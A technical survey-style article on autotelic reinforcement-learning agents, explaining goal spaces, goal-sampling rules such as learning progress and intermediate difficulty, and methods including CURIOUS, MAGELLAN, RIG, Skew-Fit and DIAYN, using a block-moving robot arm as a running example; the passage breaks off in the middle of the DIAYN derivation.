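# Choosing from a given goal space or inventing new goals: what it takes for an artificial agent to set its own goals

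## Goals, goal spaces and the question of who sets them

Most artificial agents work towards goals that a person gave them. A chess program plays to win because its programmers defined winning, and a delivery robot drives to the address on the order. Some agents choose their own goals, practise them and score themselves on the result. These are usually called *autotelic* agents, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). Many come from developmental robotics, a field that builds learning robots as models of how children learn. A designer may have listed the goals such an agent can choose from, the agent may have assembled the list from experience, or it may state its goals in an open language such as English or program code. Researchers disagree about how much of this the agent has to do itself to count as setting its own goals.

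A robot arm works at a table with a red, a blue and a green block on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Its designer has defined a goal as a final position for each block, with at most one block to a square. Each goal is therefore six numbers, a column and a row for each block, and there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 possible goals. The arm chooses among them itself. It can choose to line the blocks up along an edge or move them to the corners, but it cannot choose to build a tower, because a goal has no number for height and no two blocks may share a square. This is true even though the motors may be able to stack blocks and the arm might leave one on top of another by accident. The set of all goals that an agent's representation allows it to form is its *goal space*.

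### Reward, policy and goal

Most of the agents discussed here learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (where the blocks and the gripper are), takes an action (a movement of the arm) and ends up in a new state. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to that transition. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting this policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less because the algorithm multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ to the power k, where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

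In textbook reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a single reward function, and the agent sees only the rewards for the transitions it experiences, never the function itself. An arm that learns this way to put the blocks on three particular squares learns only that arrangement. A *goal-conditioned policy* removes this limit by taking a goal as input along with the current state and returning an action that suits both. One policy can then serve the whole goal space, and practice on one arrangement carries over to similar ones.

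The field mostly takes its definition of that second input from a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They start from psychology, where Elliot and Fryer define a goal as a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. For machines, they turn this into a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact description of the target, usually a short list of numbers (an "embedding"), and R_g is the *goal-achievement function*, which measures the agent's progress towards the target.

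For the arm, z_g could be (2, 3, 5, 5, 9, 1), meaning that the red block goes to column 2, row 3, and so on. R_g could be 1 when the blocks are within some small distance ε of their targets and 0 otherwise. It could also be graded, such as −α × D, where D is the distance between the current and target positions and α is a constant, so that the score rises towards zero as the blocks get closer to their targets. The definition needs both z_g and R_g because the same six numbers, paired with a function that gives a high score for keeping the blocks away from those squares, would give the arm a different goal. The survey also covers goals specified as target images, sentences such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", and sets of weights that balance several objectives. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), a theoretical paper on how goals shape the way agents represent their experience,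 restates this two-part account.

### The autotelic loop

An ordinary goal-conditioned agent gets its goal, and the function that scores it, from the experimenter. An autotelic agent handles both internally. Colas and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop, which for the arm runs like this:

1. The arm observes the starting state, that is, where the three blocks lie.
2. A sampling rule, usually a probability distribution over goals, draws one goal from those available.
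3. The policy takes that goal as input and moves the arm for the length of one attempt. Every transition goes into a memory.
4. The agent pulls a batch of transitions out of memory and computes rewards for them with its own goal-achievement function. No outside reward arrives at any point.
5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses those rewards to improve the policy.
6. The agent updates its goal representation, its goal-achievement function and its sampling rule, and starts again.

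Step 4 usually includes hindsight relabelling. Suppose the arm tried to put the red block on (2, 3) but left it on (4, 3). The agent can treat the attempt as a success at reaching (4, 3) and learn from it. This works only when the outcome matches a goal in the agent's goal space. If the blue block accidentally ends up on top of the red one, and no goal in the space describes that outcome, the agent can't relabel it as a success.

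Agents differ most in step 6. The loop still runs even if much of that step is switched off and the designer's choices are left in place.

### Four parts that an agent can learn or receive

Colas and colleagues list four things that an autotelic agent may have to learn in addition to its policy. A designer can also supply any of them.

| Part | What it settles | The designer supplies it | The agent learns it |
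|---|---|---|---|
| Goal descriptions | How the agent writes a goal down | Six numbers, a column and a row per block | A short code that the agent extracts from camera images |
| Support | Which goals the agent can draw at a given time | All 970,200 arrangements | Arrangements like those the arm has already reached |
| Sampling rule | How likely the agent is to draw each of them | Every arrangement equally likely | More weight on arrangements where practice is changing the success rate |
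| Goal-achievement function | How well the agent is doing | Distance from blocks to target squares | An estimate of how many steps separate the present state from the target |

The goal space can contain more goals than the support. An arm that draws only on arrangements it has already produced may begin with a few dozen goals in its support. The other arrangements that six numbers can describe are still in the goal space, and they enter the support as the arm produces them. A tower is outside the goal space because six numbers can't describe it, so more experience never adds it to the support.

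The survey then applies the word autotelic to "any architecture where the agent selects its own goals". The agent only has to sample the goals itself, so the robot arm qualifies. If the designer supplies the descriptions, the support and the goal-achievement function, the agent is a "simple" autotelic agent, and it becomes more advanced as it takes over more of these.

This is a low bar, as two of the survey's own examples show. Never Give Up is a game-playing system that maximises a mixture of the game's score and a bonus for exploring. Colas and colleagues count the mixing weight as a goal and classify the system as autotelic, even though its designers supplied the goal representation and the rewards, and the system draws the weight uniformly at random. An arm that chose its six numbers at random would qualify on the same grounds. Agent57, a successor to Never Give Up, adapts its choice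 of mixture as it learns. Its developers do not mention goals, and they present the mechanism that picks the mixture as separate from the agent. The survey counts that mechanism as part of the agent, so Agent57 "becomes autotelic" without any change to the program.

### Is selecting enough?

On one view, an agent sets its own goals if it selects them, even if someone else wrote the options. On another, it must also create at least some of the options. Technical papers shift between these views. The survey's abstract describes autotelic agents as learning to represent, generate and select their problems, and the survey says that sampling from a predefined, bounded space "falls short" of its target problem, which is acquiring skills without any given goals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later overview, also describes agents as representing and generating goals. Sigaud, Baldassarre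 and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, require the goal-generation process to be fully internal to the agent, but point out that such an agent may keep sampling from the same limited set forever. Their requirement concerns where the process runs and leaves open who chose the goals it can produce.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) has the same gap between description and practice. It describes humans as autotelic learners who invent goals as well as select them, but its own agent, a language model that practises in a text environment called Little-Zoo, only selects them. The researchers provide the instructions it can follow and the function that checks success, and they add new instructions partway through training. The agent estimates its own competence at each goal and uses this to estimate where its competence is changing.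 *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* argues that open worlds require goals the agent has never observed, and its system has a language model write new goals as program code.

There is a decent case for the permissive view. How an agent selects goals can affect what it learns. In the Little-Zoo experiments, MAGELLAN's way of choosing goals was the only one tested that let the agent master the whole of a large and changing goal space. Every agent also chooses from limited options. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) cites the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that all animal agency takes place within a framework that constrains, sometimes very tightly, the animal's real options. A cat can decide whether to scratch the couch, but not whether to shed hair. If such limits ruled out setting one's own goals, then animals could not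 set their own goals either.

The dice-throwing arm counts against this, because it only selects. Counting goals does not help much. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that the set of goals an agent can pursue characterises its degree of autonomy. If the size of the set were the measure, giving the arm a table of 20 by 20 squares would make it about 65 times more autonomous, since it could then choose among 63,520,800 arrangements, even though the arm would have done nothing to bring this about. It seems fairest to treat the survey's usage as a useful convention for naming architectures, and to leave open whether the agents it covers set their own goals in any fuller sense.

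Another way to make the same arm more versatile is to change how its goals are described. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) studies object-manipulating agents whose goals are either continuous features, like the arm's six numbers, or sets of yes-or-no statements about the scene. A statement such as "this block rests on that one" lets the arm aim to build a tower, but someone still has to put it on the list of possible statements.

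### Final goals and subgoals

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and a *subgoal* because reaching it helps with another goal. Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block in place and a green block is in the way. Moving the green block to the edge is a subgoal, and the arm should abandon that subgoal once the red block is in place. The distinction matters because a system can generate many subgoals while a person sets all of its final goals.

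In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy gives a low-level policy a sequence of goals to maximise some higher-level reward. Some methods find useful subgoals on their own, for instance by looking for states that many successful attempts share. Colas and colleagues do not count methods that discover subgoals under an external goal as autotelic. They are not quite consistent, because their classification of autotelic systems includes HAC and HIRO, two hierarchical systems of this kind.

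Language models are a clearer example, because they can phrase a subgoal in any words. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model reads a task description and the history so far, then writes the next goal in a subset of English that keeps the instructions valid and executable. Every goal it writes depends on a task description that it did not write. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), most deployed agents also act under authority that derives from a principal, the person or body that provides the goals, and existing software abstractions do not readily settle who may create or modify a goal.

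*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) reports a principle from research on software agents: an agent adopts a goal only if it believes that the goal serves other goals it already has. If this principle held without exception, every goal an agent adopted would be a subgoal, and the agent would need to have its final goals from the start.

Autotelic agents do not escape this problem entirely. Suppose the arm's sampling rule favours the arrangements at which it is improving fastest. Each arrangement looks like a final goal, since it serves no further task. But one could equally say that the designer gave the arm a single standing goal, to learn, and that all the arrangements serve it. Colas and colleagues lean towards the second description when they say that choosing by learning progress is, in a way, a learning goal itself.

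### Self-determination

In philosophy, an agent has *self-determination* to the extent that its aims are due to the agent rather than to whoever or whatever fixed them beforehand. The agent must contribute something to the content of its goals, or to its adoption of them, that its makers had not already settled, but its options can be limited.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish several kinds of autonomy, which the arm has to different degrees. It is self-driven because it keeps going without human feedback. It does not govern itself by rules it made, which they think would require some form of consciousness. They focus on authenticity, which an agent has when its actions relate to what it has individually experienced and learned. An arm that samples goals based on its own record of success has a little authenticity, since two identical arms with different early luck would go on to choose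 different arrangements from the same 970,200.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require more than this. They argue that every autonomous system pursues goals set by a designer or by nature, but that an agent proper also develops new ones. Their example is a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to get food by cracking things open with a stone, and may then adopt the goal of cracking open any object it meets. Whether this is a new final goal or only a subgoal of eating probably depends on whether the monkey keeps cracking objects open when it is full. The arm has no counterpart to either kind of goal.

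Writers on human psychology can use the same word for something stronger still. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses "autotely" for the ability to formulate goals consciously on the basis of one's own value system, and nothing in the arm's loop does this. Engineers have sometimes chosen the weaker notion on purpose. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) note that autonomy etymologically means deciding one's own rules, and that an agent with no regard for human needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They therefore equate autonomy with setting one's own goals and learning from one's own signals, and propose agents whose goal representations and goal sampling a human teacher can still influence.

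## Fixed goal spaces and the rules for choosing within them

The block-moving arm has a fixed goal space. Its designer chose six numbers, and the arm cannot add a seventh. Many early autotelic agents worked like this, and much of the research on them focused on the sampling rule, because an agent with far more goals than it has time to practise needs a way to choose the next one.

### Learning by aiming at outcomes

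Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, set out a general recipe for such agents. The designer first decides what the robot will measure about each attempt, such as the path of a ball. The measurements from one attempt are its *outcome*, and all the outcomes that those measurements could record make up the *outcome space*. In the simplest version a goal is just an outcome to reproduce, so the designer's list of measurements also fixes the goal space. The robot then repeats five steps:

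1. It observes the starting situation.
2. It samples a target outcome.
3. It searches its memory for the past attempt whose situation and outcome come closest to the present situation and the target.
4. It copies the motor settings of that attempt, adds small random changes and carries out the movement.
5. It measures the outcome and stores the situation, the settings and the outcome in memory.

The memory starts with a few random movements. The score for a goal is the negative of the distance between the target and the outcome, and the robot can compute it for any stored attempt and any goal. As with hindsight relabelling, failed attempts stay useful. If a push to the right sends the ball left, the robot will find that attempt in step 3 when it later aims left.

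Forestier and colleagues tried this with the left arm of Poppy, a 3D-printed humanoid robot. Each movement lasted five seconds and depended on 32 motor settings. Two joysticks stood in front of the robot, but only the right one controlled anything. It steered a second, smaller robot that could hit a tennis ball around an arena. A fast ball switched on a light, and a ball that touched the edge made a sound. The system tracked 15 objects: the hand, the two joysticks, the small robot, the ball, the light, the sound, and eight things that the arm could not affect, two of which moved about at random. It recorded each object at ten moments during a movement, for a total of 310 numbers. A goal was a target trajectory for one of the 15 objects. Many of these trajectories were impossible, and the robot had no advance information about which.

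The experiment compared five ways of spending 5,000 attempts, which took eight to ten hours:

- making random movements, with no goals
- setting goals only for the ball
- working through seven objects in an order that the researchers wrote, from the hand to the sound
- picking an object at random, then a random trajectory for it
- picking the object on which the robot was improving most, then a random trajectory for it

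The last two covered much more of the outcome space than the others, and only they produced the light and the sound. Aiming only at the ball did no better than random movement, because the robot had not learned to reach a joystick. The researchers' fixed order worked in some runs, but in others the time for one object ran out before the robot had found the next by chance.

The reason seems to be that practice on one object led to accidental discoveries about another. When the robot aimed at the left joystick, which controlled nothing, it knocked the right one about 5% of the time. It almost never did so when it aimed at hand positions or moved at random. When it then pursued goals for the right joystick, it moved the small robot in about 15% of attempts, against less than 5% for goals involving the hand or the left joystick.

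Choosing by improvement did about as well as choosing an object at random. Three runs of each were too few to detect a small difference, but most of the benefit evidently came from having several kinds of goal to practise. The engineers supplied those kinds of goal and put both joysticks on the list of objects. The paper states that the engineer provides the representation of the goal spaces, and it leaves learning that representation to future work.

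### Large spaces can still leave things out

None of the arm's 970,200 arrangements is a tower. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated arm with three blocks a far smaller goal space that does contain towers. They described a scene by nine yes-or-no statements. Three are about whether two particular blocks are close together, and six are about whether one particular block is above another. The answers can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the agent can physically reach 35 of these combinations, including stacks of two or three blocks and pyramids.

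So the size of a goal space is a poor guide to how open it is, since a space of 35 goals includes a kind of goal that a space of nearly a million leaves out. The smaller space has gaps too, because no combination of the nine answers specifies where on the table a stack should be.

The largest hand-built example is probably XLand, a simulated 3D world that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built at DeepMind (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). Its goals are logical formulas made of *predicates*, yes-or-no statements about the current state of the world. Each predicate states that one thing is, or is not, near, on, seeing or holding another. The things are players, floors, and movable objects in three colours and four shapes. A goal is a list of options, and it is met when all the predicates in any one option are true at once. One goal might be "hold a purple sphere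 while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent".

The goal-achievement function follows directly from the formula. Write φ_ij(s) for the jth predicate of option i, which is 1 if the predicate is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The reward is then

r(s) = max over i of ( min over j of φ_ij(s) ).

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is satisfied. The player receives this reward at every time step, so its task is to keep the formula true for as long as possible.

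XLand has about 200 predicates, which gives 1,313,400 ways to pick three for one option and about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ ways to fill three options. Stooke and colleagues put the number of distinct goals at more than 10¹⁸. The real number is likely somewhat lower, because reordering the options doesn't change the goal, and that alone divides the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ by about six. XLand's goal space is still hundreds of billions of times larger than the arm's.

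This format can express any Boolean formula, but only over the predicates that the designers wrote. If all 200 predicates have the same values in two states of the world, every goal in the space gives those states the same reward. No XLand goal can require a player to touch three floors in a particular order, because the reward depends on the present state and no predicate records where the player has been. Adding options to a formula does not remove this limit.

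XLand also shows that an agent can be trained on a large goal space without choosing its own goals. Its agents receive their goals as part of their input, so they are not autotelic, even by the permissive definition in the survey of autotelic agents. A training process generates the tasks and adjusts them as the agents improve, and Stooke and colleagues found that this worked much better than drawing tasks uniformly. After training on 700,000 games, an XLand agent could play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training. The goals of these games were already in the goal space, however. The hider's goal, for example, is the single predicate "the opponent does not see me".

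### Choosing by difficulty and choosing by progress

An agent that samples goals uniformly from a large space wastes much of its practice on ones it has already mastered or cannot yet reach. Researchers have mostly tried two remedies.

One is to practise goals of intermediate difficulty. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define these as the goals g for which

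R_min ≤ R(g) ≤ R_max,

where R(g) is the probability that the current policy reaches g within the time allowed. They set the limits at 0.1 and 0.9. Below the lower limit the agent succeeds too seldom to learn much from its rewards, and above the upper one it has little left to learn.

Their system, GoalGAN, finds such goals with two neural networks, a discriminator and a generator. The agent practises a batch of goals, and the system labels each one by whether the agent's success rate on it fell between the limits. The discriminator learns from these labels to distinguish goals within the limits from those outside them. The generator learns to turn random numbers into goals that the discriminator classifies as within them. The agent then trains on the generated goals and some older ones, and the cycle repeats. As the policy improves, the generated goals become harder.

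The paper describes this as letting an agent generate its own reward functions. In its experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, however, every goal was an (x, y) position, and every reward function checked whether the robot had come close enough to that position. The generator learned how to sample positions from a space the researchers had defined, so it could produce a position nobody had listed but not a different kind of goal, such as standing on two legs.

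Difficulty is a poor guide to choosing goals when success depends on events the agent can't control. If someone bumps the table during half of the arm's attempts at one arrangement, the success rate for that arrangement will stay near 0.5, and so between the limits, however much the arm practises. Florensa and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that whenever a goal is reachable, some policy reaches it reliably. That assumption is reasonable for a robot walking to a position in a simulator, but much less so for a robot in a house with people in it.

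The other remedy is to choose goals by *learning progress*, the rate at which success at a goal is changing. An arrangement whose success rate is stuck at 0.5 then gets no special priority. In *CURIOUS*, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a simulated arm with two cubes. They divided its goals into modules, each with its own goal space and reward function: reaching a point with the gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, placing a cube at a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other.

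The CURIOUS agent spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself. Its competence C at a module is its success rate over the last 300 tests, and its learning progress LP is that rate minus the rate over the 300 tests before. With N modules, the agent picks module i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|.

The second term favours modules where success is changing quickly. The vertical bars make a fall count as much as a rise, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. The first term spreads a share ε of the choices evenly across all modules, which lets the agent detect when a module that used to be too hard has become learnable. Colas and colleagues set ε to 0.4. After picking a module, the agent draws a goal uniformly from within it. It uses the same probabilities to choose which module to study when it trains on stored experience.

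In these experiments the agent always learned to reach first and to push second, but the order in which it learned the other two modules varied from run to run. A few lucky early successes at stacking raised the measured progress there, so the agent practised stacking more and succeeded more often. The agent's own history thus had a modest influence on its choice of goals.

Two tests compared CURIOUS with the same agent picking modules at random. In one, the researchers shifted the agent's perception of one cube by 0.05 units, equal to the tolerance for success, and performance on that cube collapsed. CURIOUS recovered 95% of its earlier overall performance after 43,000 episodes, and the random version after 78,000. In the other test, they added up to seven impossible modules, which involved pushing cubes that were out of reach. With four real modules and seven impossible ones, an agent choosing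 at random picks an impossible one 64% of the time. The CURIOUS formula can reduce this to about 25%, which comes from the share of choices it spreads evenly across all modules. The advantage of CURIOUS grew with the number of impossible modules.

Researchers have not settled whether learning progress is the better criterion in general. Florensa and colleagues report that SAGG-RIAC, an older progress-based method, explored less efficiently than GoalGAN in their experiments. Gaven and colleagues consider learning progress particularly robust and cite several experiments in which people seem to follow it too. Each group favours the criterion its own system uses, and their tasks differ.

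### One record, several choices

A small example shows how much the formula matters. Suppose an agent has three modules, and its success rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 at module A, stayed at 0.9 at B, and fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 at C. Absolute learning progress is therefore 0.3 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C. If the agent samples modules in proportion to these numbers, A gets 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the practice, B gets none and C gets 25%.

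Akakzia and colleagues used a slightly different rule for their agent with 35 goals, multiplying absolute progress by 1 − C, where C is the current success rate. If two modules are changing at the same speed, the agent is more likely to choose the one it is worse at. Under this rule, module A scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and module C scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so their shares are about 88% and 12%.

Other rules produce other choices from the same record:

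| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute progress | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Absolute progress, with an even share of ε = 0.4 | 58% | 13% | 28% |
| Absolute progress × (1 − success rate) | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Rising success only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Success between 0.1 and 0.9, each module treated as one goal | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The rule that counts only rising success resembles the one used on the Poppy robot, which made 20% of choices at random and otherwise gave weight only to objects with positive average progress. Under that rule, an agent that is forgetting C would hardly ever return to it. The difficulty rule is sensitive to its upper limit in this example. Lowering the limit from 0.9 to 0.85 removes B from the agent's practice, and lowering it to 0.78 removes C as well. Florensa and colleagues, however, found that moving the limit anywhere between 0.75 and 1 made almost no difference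 to their final results.

The agent's experience is identical in every row of the table. Whether it keeps returning to C depends on whether the formula its designers wrote takes an absolute value, though an observer might conclude that the agent had decided to repair a fading skill. The success rates come from the agent's own performance, but none of these systems lets it decide that fading skills matter.

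Designers also choose how to measure success. An estimate from 300 tests is noisy. A module that succeeds half the time regardless of practice will appear to change by about three percentage points between sets of tests. Taking the absolute value of the change makes all of that noise look like progress, although it is small beside module A's 30 points. Some agents can also adapt to a task over several attempts, so their first attempt may be a poor guide to how well they will do after adapting. For these agents, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring how performance after adaptation changes over training, but leaves testing the idea to future work.

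### Learning progress over thousands of instructions

CURIOUS tracks success rates for a handful of modules. Tracking them for each separate goal is harder when goals are written in English, because there can easily be thousands. In Little-Zoo, a text world built by Gaven and colleagues, the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water and feeds animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, which makes about 20 million combinations. The researchers sampled 25,000 of them for the main experiment and trained the agent for 500,000 episodes. That gives an average of 20 attempts per goal, far too few to see whether success at any one goal is rising. Also, 80% of the goals are impossible, usually because the scene lacks something the instruction needs, and only 0.1%, about 25 goals, involve growing a carnivore, the hardest task.

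Earlier systems got around this in two ways. Some paused training at intervals to test the agent on every goal, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation. Others had an expert sort the goals into groups, and the agent tracked one success rate per group. Grouping works if the expert knows which goals are alike, but it ignores differences within a group and any skill that carries over from one group to another. Akakzia and colleagues didn't need an expert because they grouped goals by when the agent first reached them, assuming that it reaches easier goals earlier.

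MAGELLAN has a language model estimate success instead. The system feeds a goal to the model as text, takes the model's internal representation of it, and passes that through a small network that outputs a probability of success. It trains both on the results of recent episodes. Because the model represents similar sentences in similar ways, a success at growing one plant also raises the estimate for growing others. MAGELLAN keeps older copies of the estimator, so that it can compute progress for any goal, including one that the agent has never tried:

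ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |.

Here C_now and C_earlier are the current and earlier estimators. The agent samples goals in proportion to this number, except for a share it chooses at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training. The language model has to keep learning for this to work well; results were poor when the researchers froze it and trained only the small network.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups to reach 90% success in all four categories of possible goal: grasping objects, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. The comparison included uniform sampling and a version that tracked each goal separately. A version with expert-defined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN because the experts had put all the impossible goals into a separate group. When exploring at random, that version chose among five groups and so picked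 an impossible goal one time in five, whereas MAGELLAN chose among individual goals, four in five of which were impossible. Knowing in advance which goals are impossible helps a lot, but in a less artificial setting there may be nobody who can provide that knowledge.

The estimator also generalized to goals outside the training set. Its predictions there were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for the version that tracked each goal separately, which assumed zero competence on new goals because it had no information about them. The estimator did worst on carnivore goals, with an error of 0.30. The researchers then replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was learning about carnivores at that point, MAGELLAN continued with the new carnivore goals and roughly matched the expert groups. If the agent was making no progress on any goal, the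 expert groups again found the next learnable goals sooner.

These results come from a small, 248-million-parameter language model in an orderly text world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to real-world learning. Within those limits, MAGELLAN works out which goals are alike, a task that used to need an expert.

Even a perfect estimate of learning progress measures only how fast the agent is improving at a goal, not what that improvement makes possible later. Poppy's left joystick was worth practising mainly because it led to the right joystick. To account for this, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, combine measured learning progress with a language model's estimates of how much learning a goal would help with other goals later and whether practising it directly is likely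 to produce progress now. They tested the method on 256 goals, written in words, in the survival game Craftax. When the aim was to do well across all the goals, the benefit depended on how the learner carried skills from one goal to another. Some learners only learned a little faster, while others made larger gains that lasted to the end of training.

Some sampling rules now combine a language model's judgement of which goals are worth practising with the agent's own results. That judgement may differ from a person's. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found that most of the five models tested either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly, while people explored gradually and differed from one another.

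## Goal spaces learned from experience

The block-moving arm can't aim for a tower because its designer described goals with six numbers. Suppose the arm had a camera and its goals were pictures instead. A picture can show a tower as easily as a row of blocks, so the designer wouldn't have to add height to the list. But almost all possible pictures are useless as goals. A colour image of 48 by 48 pixels contains 6,912 numbers, and choosing them at random gives static that no arrangement of blocks could match. The arm needs a way to come up with pictures of scenes that could really occur, and to tell how close it has come to one.

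### Sampling goals from compressed images

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used one neural network, a variational autoencoder, for both jobs. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the image's *latent code*, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Training pushes the decoder to rebuild images accurately. It also keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve will usually resemble the code of a real image. Their system, RIG (reinforcement learning with imagined goals), works like this:

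1. A robot arm moves at random while its camera collects images.
2. The autoencoder trains on the images, and the system fits a bell curve to each number in the resulting codes.
3. The system draws a code z_g from those curves, and the arm pursues it as a goal.
4. At each step the encoder turns the new camera image into a code z, and the reward is r = −‖z − z_g‖, the negative of the straight-line distance between the two codes.
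5. The policy trains on stored transitions with hindsight relabelling, but only half of the substitute goals are states that the arm reached later in the same attempt. The other half are fresh draws from the curves.
6. From time to time the autoencoder trains further on a mixture of old and new images.

The system compares codes rather than pixels because two nearly identical scenes can differ in many pixels. The choice of distance between codes also matters. Nair and colleagues tried one that accounts for the encoder's uncertainty and has a justification in probability theory, but they used plain straight-line distance because it worked much better in a simulated pushing task.

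On a real arm, RIG learned to push a puck to the position shown in a photograph. Over 15 trials the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for a standard relabelling method that worked on raw pixels. In simulation, Nair and colleagues trained the arm with two pucks and then tested it with none, one or two. It coped with all three cases, whereas a fixed list of coordinates would have needed rewriting. The arm set its own goals as practice for goals that people would set later, and in all these tests the researchers supplied the target pictures.

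RIG can also set goals that the arm cannot reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that the method assumes every state in its data is reachable at any time. If a blue puck was on the table yesterday and a red one is there today, RIG may still set a goal with the blue puck in it. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025) adds that some imagined scenes may be physically implausible.

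### Favouring rarely seen states

RIG tends to draw the kinds of goals it has already seen most often. If the arm has seldom opened a door, it will seldom aim for an open one. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, corrected for this by giving rare states more weight when the generative model trains. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = q(s)^α, with α between −1 and 0,

where q(s) is the current model's estimate of how common the state is.

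Suppose the door is closed in 98% of the stored images and open in 2%, and treat these as the only two states. With α = 0, every image counts equally and open doors make up 2% of the training data. With α = −0.5, their share rises to about 12.5%, and with α = −1 it reaches 50%. The retrained model then generates open-door goals more often, so the arm practises opening the door more often and the next batch of images contains more open doors.

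Pong and colleagues tested this on a real robot that had to open a door. With RIG alone, the robot began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit added, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, with a final success rate of 95%.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, repeated reweighting leads to a uniform distribution over all valid states, even if nobody knows beforehand which states are valid. The proof assumes unlimited samples and well-behaved learning. It also assumes that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals, and that its attempts have some chance of ending in any valid state. This last condition assumes away much of the difficulty, because exploration is hard precisely when that chance is tiny.

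### How far past experience limits the goals

Colas and colleagues object that such agents can sample goals only within the *convex hull* of goals they have already encountered, and that this drastically limits the discovery of new behaviour. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

RIG can draw codes outside the hull of its past codes, so the objection, taken literally, is not quite right about it. Suppose the past codes are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), whose hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). RIG fits a separate bell curve to each coordinate, so it can draw (0, 2), which is off the line. It can also draw (3, 3), because bell curves have no end point. This probably doesn't help much, since such a code may not decode to a possible scene.

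More importantly, the hull can grow. Pong and colleagues put a simulated agent in a map of four rooms, 11 units on a side. The agent always started in the same room and reached whatever goal it chose with a random error of about 0.06 units. When it sampled goals uniformly from past experience, it mostly kept choosing ones near the start. With Skew-Fit, its goals soon spread almost evenly over all four rooms. The agent kept aiming at the edge of the area it had seen, landing slightly beyond it, and using the new positions to set its next goals, so small steps eventually led to goals several rooms from the start.

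The objection is stronger where there is no gradual path to a new outcome. An arm can't work up to a tower through slightly more tower-like arrangements of blocks on the table. One block has to end up on another, probably by accident, before the arm has a stack to imitate. In a lifting task in *Skew-Fit*, the agent practised lifting more and more after a few accidental lifts, while under the other methods the rate of lifts hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps. But Skew-Fit could give lifts extra weight only after those first few had happened.

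The goals are also limited in form. Each is a single scene, so, as in XLand, no goal can require events to happen in a particular order. Experience can greatly extend the support, and retraining can change which scene a code stands for, but every goal is still a single scene that the camera could show.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

An agent can also build a goal space by learning a behavior for each of a set of arbitrary labels. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that gives an agent a fixed number of *skills*, each with a label z, without specifying what any skill should do. For each attempt, the system draws a label at random and gives it to the policy as an input. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the label from the states the agent visits. The agent earns more reward when its states make the label easier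 to predict.

The reward comes from *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about which skill is running before anyone looks at the agent, and H(Z|S) for the uncertainty that remains after seeing its state. Then

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

The first uncertainty is the average of −log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing label z. The second is the average of −log p(z|s), where p(z|s) is the probability that label z is running, given state s. Writing E for an average over skills and the states they visit, and substituting, gives

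I(Z;S) = E[ log p(z|s) − log p(z) ].

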